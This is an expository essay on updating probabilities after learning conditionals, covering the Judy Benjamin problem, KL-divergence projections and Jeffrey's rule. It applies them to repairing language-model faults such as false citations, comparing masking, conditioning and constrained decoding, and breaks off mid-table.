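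The last requirement is the popular answer itself, so Douven and Romeijn's case depends on how well they answer Williams, who held that a message of certainty is a reason to condition. They reply with a counterexample. Sarah and Marian plan to have sundowners, drinks at sunset, at the Westcliff hotel. Sarah thinks they can sit inside if it rains. Marian learns from the staff that a wedding party will occupy the inside area in that case, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they cannot have sundowners there.

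Suppose Sarah gave rain a probability of 40% and thought they would still have their drinks in 75% of the cases where it rained. "Rain and drinks" then had a probability of 30%. If she conditions on this being false, rain keeps 10 of the remaining 70 percentage points, so its probability falls to about 14%. Sarah would then think rain much less likely because somebody booked a room.

Eva and colleagues agree that Sarah should not do this, but they defend conditioning. In their view, Sarah learns the conditional and also that something will keep them from sitting inside if it rains, an obstacle she considers independent of the weather. In the numbers above, the obstacle had a 25% probability whether or not it rained. Conditioning on it as well leaves 10 percentage points for rain and 15 for no rain, so the probability of rain stays at 40%.

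Judy's officer gives no reason for his statement, and the right answer depends on what the reason is. Suppose he is certain that she is not in Red Second because a river turns every patrol that enters Red territory toward the headquarters area. The river does not affect whether Judy entered Red territory, so the probability of Red stays at 1/2. If instead a lookout can see all of Red Second and finds nobody there, Judy should condition on not being there, and the probability of Red falls to 1/3.

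McNamara (2024), in *Learning 'If'*, derives the fixed context from Jeffrey's rule by redefining a possibility as an ordering of all the possible worlds, as if drawn from an urn without replacement. The first world drawn is the actual one. "If A, then B" is true of an ordering when the first A-world in it is also a B-world.

In Judy's case, "if Red, then HQ" is true in half of the orderings that begin in Red territory and half of those that begin in Blue, so it is independent of Red. When Judy uses Jeffrey's rule to raise the conditional's probability from 1/2 to 3/4, the probability of Red stays at 1/2. McNamara proves that this procedure always gives the same result as Adams conditioning. It also works when the officer is certain. Accepting the conditional then rules out half of the Red orderings and half of the Blue ones, so the probability of Red stays at 1/2 without the jump that Williams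 objected to.

The construction shows that a fixed context is compatible with Jeffrey's rule, but not that Judy's evidence calls for one, because drawing the worlds this way already makes every such conditional independent of its "if" part. Another objection is that judgments of this kind seem to expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. McNamara and Zhang argue in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating* that they do not.

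### Cases where the context should move

Douven and Romeijn accept that learning a conditional can lower the probability of its "if" part. In another of their examples, someone has shot a jeweler and someone has robbed him. Kate thinks that Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweler, he also shot him. Kate becomes more confident that Henry is not the robber.

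Here Kate keeps the probability of the shooting fixed and lets the probability of the robbery move. Sometimes she might want to protect both, for instance if she also knows that Henry badly needed money. For such conflicts, Douven and Romeijn propose minimizing a weighted Hellinger distance,

Σ w(x) ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²

where a larger weight w(x) makes the probability of x harder to move. They call this resistance epistemic entrenchment. In their numerical example, A without B starts at 0.70 and the new odds of B to not-B within A are 3 to 1. The weights on the two cells where B holds vary, while the other two stay at 1.

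| Weight where B holds | A and B | A without B | B outside A | Neither | A in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

With a weight of 100, B keeps its old probability of 0.20 and A's probability falls almost to zero. So the weights largely determine the answer. Douven and Romeijn have no rule for choosing them, and suggest that the choice may be a skill that cannot be reduced to calculation. Eva and colleagues call this kind of flexibility unprincipled and too vague.

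Eva and colleagues have a similar problem with their own example. Lena, a scientist, is considering several hypotheses, all of which make some experimental result E improbable. An assistant finds an error in the calculations and tells her that hypothesis H₁ actually makes E very probable. What Lena should do depends on what she already thought about E:

- If she was confident that E would occur, H₁ now fits her expectations and becomes more probable.
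- If she was confident that E would not occur, H₁ now conflicts with her expectations and becomes less probable.
- If she had no view about E, the probability of H₁ stays the same.

The M-projection, which Eva and colleagues recommend, keeps the probability of H₁ fixed in all three cases. They respond by separating interpretation from updating. Lena first decides what the message implies, which may include a constraint on H₁, and only then minimizes KL(P‖Q). If she gave E a probability above 1/2, she adds the constraint that H₁ must become more probable. If she gave it less than 1/2, H₁ must become less probable, and at exactly 1/2 its probability must not change. In a variant, the probability of H₁ also stays fixed when her probability for E was close to 1/2.

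These constraints require H₁ to become more probable but don't specify by how much. KL(P‖Q) is smallest when H₁ keeps its old probability. For any distribution that raises the probability of H₁, there is another that raises it by less and is closer to P, so none that satisfies the constraints is closest. Lena therefore has to decide for herself how much more probable H₁ has become before she can apply the rule.

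### The argument from accuracy

Eva and colleagues do not rest their case for the M-projection on Judy. They argue from accuracy, in four steps:

1. An agent should follow Leitgeb and Pettigrew's norm and minimize the expected inaccuracy of her new beliefs, as judged by her old ones. The measure of accuracy must be strictly proper, meaning that people always expect their own current beliefs to be more accurate than any others.
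2. The resulting rule must agree with Jeffrey's rule, which Eva and colleagues secure by requiring an f-divergence.
3. For any strictly proper measure, the expected loss from adopting Q instead of keeping P is a Bregman divergence, a family that includes squared Euclidean distance.
4. KL divergence is the only divergence that belongs to both families, and it does so only with the old beliefs first, as KL(P‖Q).

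The matching measure of accuracy is the logarithmic score, which assigns beliefs Q an inaccuracy of −log Q(w) when w is the true state. Under Judy's old beliefs, with Blue as a single cell, the expected inaccuracy is 1.112 if she keeps Red at 1/2 and 1.114 if she adopts the I-projection, so keeping the probability of the context fixed is very slightly better.

Someone who prefers another score, such as the Brier score, could reject the result. Eva and colleagues answer that they derive the logarithmic score, rather than assume it, from two norms that many philosophers already accept: expected accuracy and Jeffrey's rule. They count this as evidence for the score.

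A more serious difficulty is that expected inaccuracy is calculated using the old beliefs. Judy has just learned to give Red Second a probability of 1/8, yet the calculation still weights her inaccuracy there by the old probability of 1/4. If the officer rules out Red Second, every acceptable set of beliefs has infinite expected inaccuracy under the logarithmic score, for the same reason that a ban has no M-projection. Eva and colleagues use conditioning for that case, but it does not follow from their accuracy norm with that score.

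### Why the context might move

Williams's objection is the best-known reason for letting the probability of Red fall. Bovens (2010) also analyzed the case where the officer is certain, in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*. According to Eva and colleagues, Bovens first concluded that the probability of Red should change but later retracted the analysis.

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, offers a different defense of the I-projection. On his account, Judy is being charitable to her informant, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. She assumes that the report leaves out no relevant information.

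Grünwald and Halpern, like Caticha in his argument from large numbers, point out that the I-projection is almost exactly right when the constraint is an average observed over many independent cases. Suppose headquarters drops 1,000 patrols at random and later counts them, and Judy learns only that three quarters of the patrols in Red territory are in Red's headquarters area. The most probable number of patrols in Red is about 467 rather than 500. A 3-to-1 split is less improbable among 467 patrols than among 500, and this outweighs the slight improbability of only 467 landing in Red.

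The example works because chance alone produced the 3-to-1 split. If a river had produced it, the split would not be evidence of how many patrols entered Red territory. Judy's officer is also giving an opinion about one patrol, so the case for treating his figure as a count is weak.

### Conditioning on the message itself

Grove and Halpern avoid choosing a distance. In their treatment, Judy conditions on having received the officer's report. This requires a larger space of possibilities that includes the officer's possible beliefs as well as Judy's possible locations.

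They make five assumptions. The officer's beliefs are a probability distribution over the four areas. Judy considers all such distributions equally likely. The officer always truthfully reports his probability of Red HQ given Red, and nothing else. He rounds the number slightly. Judy trusts him, so her probability of being in any area is the average of the probabilities he might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Under these assumptions, the officer's probability of Blue is independent of the number he reports, so Judy's probability of Blue stays at 1/2.

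Grove and Halpern acknowledge that other assumptions are possible. Even "equally likely" is ambiguous, because a uniform distribution over probabilities is not uniform over their squares.

A different larger space supports the other side. Divide the map into many small plots of equal size, and suppose that the officer's evidence has ruled out some of them, with every set of surviving plots equally likely. Judy learns that three times as many plots survive in Red HQ as in Red Second. Among the sets that fit this report, typically about 61% of the plots survive in Red HQ, 20% in Red Second and 50% in Blue. Blue's probability is then about 0.55, and it approaches 2/3 as the reported odds grow. The I-projection also raises Blue's probability, but for this report it gives a different value. The result assumes that the evidence rules out each plot independently of its neighbors, which is unrealistic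 for a lookout.

So conditioning on the message can leave the probability of Blue unchanged or raise it, but it cannot reproduce the I-projection in general. Grünwald and Halpern credit this result to Seidenfeld (1986), who strengthened earlier work by Friedman and Shimony (1971). Under conditioning, Judy's present probability of Blue, 1/2, must equal the average of her possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each message is. If the officer always announces odds of this kind, the I-projection would make that average greater than 1/2, because it raises Blue above 1/2 for every announcement except even odds.

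Philosophers call this requirement the reflection principle. *Superconditioning* (2024) emphasizes that it also applies when an agent does not learn that some proposition is true, so it applies to Judy even though she received only a probability. Grove and Halpern ask whether Judy should become more confident of being in Blue territory even before the radio message, if she knew in advance that it would give uneven odds.

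In the three-prisoners puzzle, conditioning failed because the jailer's answer was not equally likely under every possibility it left open. Statisticians call this requirement of equal likelihood "coarsening at random". Grünwald and Halpern show that it always holds when the possible reports don't overlap. With two overlapping reports, it fails for at least one of them unless the overlap has probability zero or one. Jeffrey's rule has a similar condition within each cell of the partition.

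They found no useful counterpart for the I-projection. They considered reports that state the probabilities of two overlapping sets, a simpler case than Judy's. Suppose the agent might receive either of two such reports. The I-projection can match conditioning in the larger space for both only if each report is in effect a case for Jeffrey's rule, meaning that updating on one of its two numbers already produces the other. Almost no pair of numbers has this property.

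Grove and Halpern conclude that there is probably no satisfactory mechanical rule for all such cases. They advise asking where the information came from, and suggest that if this doesn't settle the answer, the agent may not understand the information well enough to update on it.

### The officer's protocol

In *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, McCutcheon follows that advice and rejects both standard answers. He also finds Grove and Halpern's assumptions unrealistic. Under their uniform distribution, the officer is over 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability in an interval near 0.267 as in an equally wide interval near zero. Yet an officer with good evidence that the patrol is in Red territory would give Blue a probability near zero.

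His argument against keeping Red fixed starts from an officer who has ruled out Red Second but neither Red HQ nor Blue. He could report this in two ways:

- "If you are in Red territory, you are certainly not in the Second Company Area." If Red stays fixed, Blue keeps its probability of 1/2.
- "If you are not in Red HQ, you are certainly not in Red Second." By the same reasoning Red HQ keeps its probability of 1/4, so Blue rises to 3/4.

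The officer's reporting habits determine which sentence Judy hears. If he always follows the same protocol, she learns the same thing from each sentence, that he has ruled out Red Second and nothing else, so her probability can't rationally depend on which one she hears.

McCutcheon then argues that the answer for the certain case lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Conditioning gives 2/3 because it keeps Blue twice as probable as Red HQ. But the officer's evidence might have ruled out either of them, and a small region is generally easier to rule out than a large one. It is therefore more surprising that Red HQ was not ruled out, and its probability should rise by a larger factor. He compares this to leaving a poker table and returning to find that a player who had 2% of the chips is still in the game, which should raise your estimate of that player's chances.

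To get numerical results, he simulated the officer's changing beliefs as a poker game in which the four areas are the players and each starts with $250. A longer game represents an officer with more evidence.

| Announced probability of Red HQ given Red | Blue after 75,000 hands | Blue after 250,000 hands | I-projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.527 | 0.492 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 0.664 | 0.653 | 0.667 |

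A simpler model with three regions gave 0.583 for the certain case. McCutcheon concludes that no single answer can be correct, because Judy's probability depends on how much evidence she expects headquarters to have. His range also depends on the claim that small regions are easier to rule out, which is plausible on average but can be false in a particular story.

### When the message is an instruction

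Van Fraassen's statement of the problem treats the officer's message as a constraint on Judy's beliefs. Grove and Halpern paraphrase it as the order "Make your beliefs be such that this is true!" They consider this reading hard to justify, since the officer seems to be offering her information. For a language model, however, the reading is natural, because a developer who asks for a fault rate of one quarter is asking for the rate to be made one quarter, not reporting that it is.

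This undercuts the argument from accuracy. Judy is somewhere on the map, so her beliefs can be closer to or further from the truth. But the corrected model's probabilities determine what it will write, so they are not estimates of it. The expected inaccuracy that Eva and colleagues minimize still measures how improbable the base model's typical outputs become under the corrected model. A developer may care about that a great deal, but would then be choosing the M-projection to preserve old outputs, not to satisfy a norm of rational belief.

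The argument is strong again when the model's probabilities are forecasts. Suppose a model predicts the weather and its consequences, and a hydrologist points out that heavy rain causes floods three times in four, not half the time as the model assumes. Minimizing KL(Q‖P) would make the model forecast less heavy rain, repeating Sarah's mistake. Here the correction is evidence about the world, so all the questions about Judy apply.

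The argument from reflection has much the same problem as the argument from accuracy. Reflection requires an agent's present beliefs to match the average of the beliefs she expects to hold after learning something. A developer's possible requests are not possible discoveries about one fixed fact, so the model's current citation rate need not equal its average rate after all the requests she might make. A rule that lowers the citation rate after every request is therefore not incoherent, though the developer can still object that she did not ask for fewer citations.

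McCutcheon's two reports correspond to two different repairs of a model. One is "when the model cites a source, the source must exist". If we hold the frequency of citations fixed, this replaces false citations with real ones. The other is "when the model does not cite a real source, it must not cite a false one". If we hold the frequency of real citations fixed, this deletes the false ones. For Judy, the two results contradicted each other because both reports conveyed the same fact, but a developer can choose between the two repairs.

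The wording alone may not show which repair the developer wants, so Eva and colleagues' advice to interpret before updating also applies here. It is easier to follow in this case because a developer can decide how often the model should cite, whereas Lena had to work out how much more probable her hypothesis had become. Entrenchment weights are also easier to interpret, since they can record which behaviors the developer most wants to protect.

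Vasudevan's charitable assumption, on the other hand, is no longer justified. Judy may assume that the officer has left out nothing relevant, but people who ask for a correction leave out nearly everything they want to keep. If a developer asks for fewer false citations without saying how often the model should cite, the most reasonable guess is that they want that frequency to stay the same.

### Reviewers who flag only some faults

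The request is an instruction, but the developer usually learns of the fault from evidence, so the way reviewers work corresponds to the officer's protocol. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 responses that cite a source, of which 500 cite a false one. They flag 200 of the false citations, miss the other 300 and never flag a real one.

A developer who treats every unflagged citation as real will estimate the fault rate at 20%. If her target is 25%, she will conclude that the model already meets it. The true rate is 50%, because 300 of the 800 unflagged citations (37.5%) are also false.

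An unflagged citation may be real or false, and coarsening at random explains why she can't condition on that alone. She could do so only if reviewers were as likely to leave a false citation unflagged as a real one. They never flag real citations, so they would have to leave every false one unflagged too, and there would be no flags.

Reviewers who record both kinds of verdict can mislead her in the opposite direction if they choose which citations to check. Suppose they check 40% of the false citations, because many look odd, but only 10% of the real ones. They record 200 false citations and 50 real ones, for an apparent fault rate of 80%. Grünwald and Halpern describe the same difficulty in drug trials. Patients who drop out leave no final measurement, and the drug may have affected them differently from those who stayed. The remaining patients represent everyone only if dropping out was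 unrelated to the outcome.

The developer can't tell from the reports alone whether this condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of reports is consistent with coarsening at random. The 200 flags in the first example would fit a fault rate of 20% with reviewers who miss nothing equally as well as a model whose citations are all false with reviewers who flag one in five at random. To find the actual rate, the developer needs a thorough check of randomly chosen responses. With 100 responses, her estimate would usually be within about ten percentage points of the truth.

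## Corrections inside a text: earlier words and later words

Judy's problem recurs whenever a language model continues words it has already written. Suppose every citation begins with "According to" and names its source a few words later. Any error is in the name, but correcting the name can still change how often the model writes "According to". In the running example, situation A now means that the response contains this phrase. The base model writes it in half of its responses, and half of those name a false source.

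### How the chain rule weights each prefix

The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of Q/P for a whole text is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) · KL( Q(· | h) ‖ P(· | h) )

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) · KL( P(· | h) ‖ Q(· | h) )

The sums run over every prefix h, including the empty one. Q(h) is the probability that a text from the corrected model begins with h. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) state the rule for any two models in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, so swapping P and Q in the first line gives the second.

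Both lines add up the changes in the next-token probabilities. KL(Q‖P) weights the change after each prefix by how often the corrected model reaches that prefix, and KL(P‖Q) by how often the base model does. Writing "According to" less often can therefore lower KL(Q‖P) but not KL(P‖Q), as in Judy's case. If the fault rate after the phrase must fall from one half to one quarter, the phrase appears in 46.7% of responses under the I-projection, by the exp(−d) law, and stays at 50% under the M-projection.

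Because the weights in KL(P‖Q) are fixed, the M-projection is also easier to compute. If each request concerns only the next token after some particular prefix, minimizing KL(P‖Q) splits into a separate problem for each prefix. Under KL(Q‖P) the problems are linked, since the best probability for a word depends on how far Q must diverge from P in the text that may follow it.

The M-projection leaves the phrase's probability unchanged only if the request is about what follows the phrase. If the request is to halve false citations across all responses, both projections follow Jeffrey's rule and lower that probability to 41.7%.

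For small corrections the difference hardly matters. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study small adjustments to a model's internal state as it writes. They split the effect of an adjustment on the slope of KL(Q‖P) into a direct part, at the current token, and an indirect part, through the later text that follows from it. As the adjustments get smaller, the indirect part shrinks faster than the direct one. Similarly, in the running example, lowering the fault rate from 50% to 45% lowers the phrase's probability only from 50% to 49.9%.

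### Two ways to ban the fault

A developer who wants no false sources at all can condition the model's distribution over whole responses on their containing none. Another method, masking, lets the model write as usual until the next token would complete a false source, then sets that token's probability to zero and rescales the probabilities of the other tokens. Both methods change the later words, but only conditioning also changes the earlier ones.

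The table compares the two bans with weaker requests. In some rows, the base model follows the phrase with a false source 99% of the time instead of 50%.

| False sources after the phrase | Correction | Responses with the phrase | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | I-projection | 46.7% | 0.063 | 0.074 |
| 50% to 25% | M-projection | 50% | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| 50% to 0% | Conditioning | 33.3% | 0.288 | infinite |
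| 50% to 0% | Masking | 50% | 0.347 | infinite |
| 99% to 1% | I-projection | 1.1% | 0.682 | 3.82 |
| 99% to 1% | M-projection | 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 99% to 0% | Conditioning | 1.0% | 0.683 | infinite |
| 99% to 0% | Masking | 50% | 2.30 | infinite |

The chain rule splits the KL divergence from the original model into a part from the phrase and a part from what follows it. When 99% of the continuations are faulty, conditioning gives a divergence of 0.683, of which 0.638 comes from almost dropping the phrase and only 0.046 from changing what follows. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Masking leaves the phrase's probability unchanged, so the first part is zero, but changing what follows adds log 100, about 4.6, in the half of responses that contain the phrase.

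A user of the conditioned model would notice that it has almost stopped mentioning sources. Nearly all its responses are of a kind that the base model wrote without a citation. The masked model begins citations as often as before, but it always continues them in a way that the base model did one time in a hundred. Those continuations may be good, but they may also be rare because the base model had nothing suitable to cite. In that case, the masked model will name a real source that doesn't support the claim, since the ban only requires the source to exist.

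Avoidance is better when making no attempt is better than making a poor one. If a model gets drug doses wrong 99% of the time, it should probably stop giving them unprompted. Masking is better when the text can't avoid the situation, as in a legal brief, which must cite cases. Even then, the developer should first read a sample of the rare continuations, because masking makes them a hundred times as common.

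Cohen and colleagues draw a related distinction between setting a token by intervention and conditioning on it. Inserting a token at a given position leaves the distribution of the earlier text unchanged. Selecting texts that already have the token there changes that distribution, because some openings lead to the token more often than others. Masking resembles inserting the token, and whole-response conditioning resembles selecting the texts.

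### Looking ahead

A developer can condition whole responses without generating and discarding them. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, give the exact correction for each token. Let R(h) be the probability that the base model, continuing from prefix h, finishes with an acceptable response. The corrected probability of token y after h is

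Q(y | h) = P(y | h) · R(h followed by y) / R(h)

When we multiply these along a whole response, every R in the middle cancels. This leaves the conditioned distribution, which is the base model's probability for the response, times 1 if the response is acceptable and 0 if it is not, divided by the value of R at the start.

In the running example, R is 1/2 after "According to", 1 after any other opening and 3/4 at the start, so the phrase "According to" gets a probability of 0.5 × (1/2)/(3/4), or one third. If 99% of the continuations of that phrase were faulty, its probability would be 0.5 × 0.01/0.505, or about 1%. Masking uses the same formula but sets R to 1 for every token that does not itself complete a fault.

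Meng and colleagues describe their solution as minimizing KL(P‖Q). That can't be right for a ban, which has no M-projection, but the formula is correct as the minimizer of KL(Q‖P). They also extend it to rates. If a share r of responses should be acceptable, R(h) gives way to

α R(h) + β (1 − R(h)), where α = r / R(start) and β = (1 − r) / (1 − R(start))

With r at 87.5%, the phrase again falls to 41.7%, so this is Jeffrey's rule written token by token.

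For rewards, Cohen and colleagues replace R with the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's continuations, where β is now the strength of the KL penalty. The context constraint has the same form, with λ times its score as the exponent. The average is 0.877 after "According to", which is Judy's factor exp(−d), and 1 after any other opening. The fall from 50% to 46.7% is therefore a look-ahead correction, in which "According to" loses probability because of what may follow it.

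### Do correct tokens add up to a correct response?

Zhang and colleagues aim for the conditioned distribution over whole outputs but train on a target for each token. This target sets the probabilities of unwanted tokens to zero and rescales the rest. They argue that a model that matches every token target also matches the whole-output target, because next-token probabilities define a language model.

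The argument is sound only if the token targets are the conditional probabilities of the whole-output target, and zeroing and rescaling doesn't generally produce those. Zhang and colleagues say a token should ideally count as unwanted only when the text up to and including it is no longer acceptable. "According to" can still lead to a real source, so its token target stays at 50%, but the whole-output target requires 33.3%. A model that matched every token target perfectly would have the masked distribution.

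Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that, at any step, masking and conditioning give the same next-token probabilities if and only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to an acceptable finish. A ban on a misspelling that is equally likely after every opening would satisfy this condition. Most faults that concern developers are more common in some situations than in others, so banning them does not satisfy it.

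The annotations can also move the result in the opposite direction. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues assume that an undesirable phrase is undesirable from its first token, which they consider reasonable as long as good replacements don't begin with the same words. Here, real and false citations both begin with "According to". If those words counted as unwanted, their token target would be zero, and the model would lose its real citations along with the false ones. The same ban can therefore leave the phrase at 50%, 33.3% or 0%, depending on how the developer translates the ban into token targets.

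Their training objective also favors keeping the phrase, because it averages over texts from the base model. Each prefix h has weight P(h), whichever direction of KL the method uses at each token, so a model in training can't improve its score by avoiding a prefix.

Zhang and colleagues' paper already contains the remedy. They point out that Meng and colleagues' result could supply the token targets when annotators label only whole responses. If the token targets include the look-ahead factor, matching all of them gives the whole-response target.

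### Evidence from constrained decoding

Most of the evidence on masking comes from formatting. Developers often need output in a strict format, such as JSON (a text format for data) or SQL (a database query language). They mask every token that would break the format, a technique called constrained decoding. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies use it widely in production, including in OpenAI's programming interface.

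*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distortion with strings of five binary digits. The base model assigns equal probability to all 32 strings, but the format allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. An opening 0 corresponds to "According to" in that it can lead to a fault, here in 15 of 16 cases. Conditioning gives each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. Masking lets the model begin with 0 half the time and then forces the other four zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

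Masking changes the probability ratios between valid outputs, which conditioning preserves and *AdapTrack* (2025) aims to keep. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that masking divides the probability of each valid text by the product of the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step. In a response with a real citation, the allowed tokens have a total probability of one half at one step, so masking doubles the response's probability. Masking leaves the probabilities of responses without citations unchanged, whereas conditioning would multiply the probabilities of both kinds of response by 4/3.

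Nie and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the masked and conditioned distributions for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, and reached 0.996 on strings of correctly nested brackets. However, the base model produced a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts, so the ratios that conditioning preserves may be mostly noise in that case.

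The distortion also occurs in diffusion language models, which don't write left to right but start with a text full of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) finds that the finished texts deviate from the conditioned distribution even if each round samples exactly from the valid completions that the model currently predicts, because the model's predictions change after each round.

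The distortion can also make the output worse. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) describe a model that may not use words of more than five letters. It writes "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and cannot finish the word "mortgage". No token so far has broken the rule, but the sentence has no sensible continuation that obeys it.

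Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, develops several texts in parallel, dropping unpromising ones and copying promising ones. Compared with masking alone, it raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.90 on JSON and from 0.18 to 0.53 on writing formal descriptions of goals. It brought no gain on generating molecules or matching text patterns, where the token-level check already ruled out every prefix without a valid continuation. The JSON test measured only whether the finished document was valid, so the improvement shows that the method escapes dead ends, but not that it preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid documents.

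Other methods estimate R. Meng and colleagues generate texts from the base model, label each one as acceptable or not, and train a small network to predict the label from every prefix. Özgü and colleagues estimate R from information that the format checker already computes. On 14 small formal languages, their corrections brought the output four to five times closer in KL divergence to the conditioned distribution than masking did, and one version took slightly less time than masking. Results on four database-query tasks were mixed, and masking was closest on one.

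Dang and colleagues estimate R with a simpler probability model that allows exact calculation. On a test of writing commands for other software, with 16 texts generated in parallel, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.6%. Generation took 3 to 10 times as long as without any constraint.

All these estimates are least reliable when acceptable responses are rare, which is also when conditioning and masking differ most. Nie and colleagues prove that an error of δ in the estimated chances can shift the next-token distribution by up to δ/(R − δ) in total variation, where R is the average chance of success over the allowed tokens. An error of 0.005 hardly matters when R is 0.5, but when R is 0.01 the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Meng and colleagues warn that training becomes extremely difficult when the base model rarely succeeds, and *DiNADO* (2023), which modifies their method, reports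 that the training signal fades in such cases.

Errors can also add up over a long text. If every estimate is within 10% of the truth, Meng and colleagues' general bound on the divergence from the target is about 19 for a text of 100 tokens. The bound drops to 0.19 if the estimates are consistent, meaning the estimated chance before each token equals the average of the estimated chances after it.

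Masking is called biased in this research because the goal is the conditioned distribution. That goal makes sense when the constraint is a file format, which should affect what the model writes as little as possible. In a repair, the developer may want the model to keep entering the situation where the fault used to occur, and in that case the bias is desirable.

### How far back to start over

Conditioning and masking are the two extremes of how much text a program can discard when the model cites a false source. Conditioning discards the whole response and starts again, while masking goes back only one token. The program could also go back to the words "According to" and redraw the citation from there until the source is real.

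For example, suppose that half of the citations are to articles and half to books, and that the model mentions the type before the name. Suppose also that 80% of the article citations and 20% of the book citations are false, so half of all citations are false, as before.

| Correction | Responses that cite a source | Articles among the citations | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 50% | 0 |
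| Start the response again | 33.3% | 20% | 0.288 |
| Start the citation again | 50% | 20% | 0.347 |
| Redraw only the name | 50% | 50% | 0.458 |

Restarting the citation keeps the model citing as often as before but lets it shift from articles to books, where it is more reliable. This procedure is the I-projection under the ban plus a constraint that keeps the phrase's probability at 50%. Redrawing only the name also preserves the balance between articles and books, but it diverges more from the original model. The right choice depends on whether the developer cares about that balance.

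Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026) note in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* that whether a program is correct or secure often depends on its overall structure, which no single token reveals. Such faults leave no single token to redraw, so their method checks a draft of the whole program, finds the lines responsible and rewrites them, which is closer to imaging than to conditioning. On one benchmark, 34.3% of the resulting programs were both working and secure, compared with 12.0% for the best earlier diffusion method.

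### Why prompts stay put

A prompt is also a prefix, but the user writes it, so its probability is the same under P and Q. Both lines of the chain rule therefore give it the same weight, and a corrected model can't reduce its divergence by making the prompt less common.

Requiring a certain fault rate for a single prompt fixes the probability of an event, namely a faulty response to that prompt. The I-projection and the M-projection then both follow Jeffrey's rule. If half of all users ask for a source, half will still ask after the correction, however often the model answered badly before.

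The model can still avoid the subject in its reply. Suppose that when users ask for a source, it names a false one 50% of the time, names a real one 30% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. Conditioning on no false sources gives 60% real sources and 40% refusals, while masking the false names gives 80% real sources and 20% refusals. Conditioning therefore doubles the refusals, even though it doesn't make the prompt any rarer.

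In a longer conversation, even the user's messages can change, because they depend on what the model wrote earlier. A model that rarely mentions studies will get fewer follow-up questions about them.

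## Several corrections at once or in sequence

Developers usually make more than one correction. Changing the rate of one fault also changes the rates of faults that tend to occur with it, so a later correction can undo or overshoot an earlier one unless the earlier one was a ban.

### Bans commute

Suppose a developer conditions a model on one set of permitted outputs, G₁, and then on another, G₂. An output x that both sets permit ends up with the probability

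P(x | G₁) / P(G₂ | G₁) = P(x) / P(G₁ and G₂)

The right-hand side is symmetric in the two sets, so the order makes no difference. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) gives a general proof and calls the fact folklore that authors rarely state. The usual notation for conditional probability obscures it because it omits the distribution that the evidence changes.

Zhang and colleagues present this as a practical advantage because developers don't need to list every unwanted token before they start. Training on good examples typically lacks the property. They explain that developers know a banned token's target probability, which is zero, but can't tell from a good example how probable it should be compared with everything else the model might write.

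The result holds only if the developer enforces every ban in the same way. Suppose half of a model's responses begin a citation, and half of those citations are false, a quarter outdated and a quarter sound. The developer masks the false citations and conditions on the response containing no outdated ones. The corrected model cites a source in 33.3% of its responses if the masking comes first, and in 42.9% if the conditioning comes first.

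### Changes of rate do not commute

Suppose half of a model's responses contain a false citation and half contain a wrong date. The faults tend to occur together: 40% of responses have both, 10% have only a false citation, 10% have only a wrong date, and 40% have neither. The developer wants to reduce each fault to 10% of responses.

She starts with the citations. Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of every response with a false citation by 0.2 and of every other response by 1.8. Most of the wrong dates were in responses that also had a false citation, so this step lowers wrong dates from 50% to 26%. She then cuts wrong dates to 10%, which lowers false citations from 10% to 5.5%. If she had started with the dates, the model would have ended up with 10% false citations and 5.5% wrong dates.

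Diaconis and Zabell proved in 1982 that two such updates commute exactly when neither changes the probabilities that the other sets, a condition they called Jeffrey independence. Wagner restates the result in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. The two faults here are far from meeting this condition.

A ban and a change of rate don't commute either. If the developer bans false citations and then sets wrong dates to 10%, she meets both requests. In the opposite order, the ban removes most of the remaining wrong dates and leaves their rate at 2.7%. Applying bans first is therefore better, because rescaling can't bring back an output that has zero probability.

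### Repeating the corrections until both hold

The developer can correct the citations again, then the dates, and so on. Statisticians call this iterative proportional fitting, or iterative scaling, and use it to adjust tables of counts to known row and column totals.

| | Both faults | Only false citation | Only wrong date | Neither | All false citations | All wrong dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
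| Base model | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
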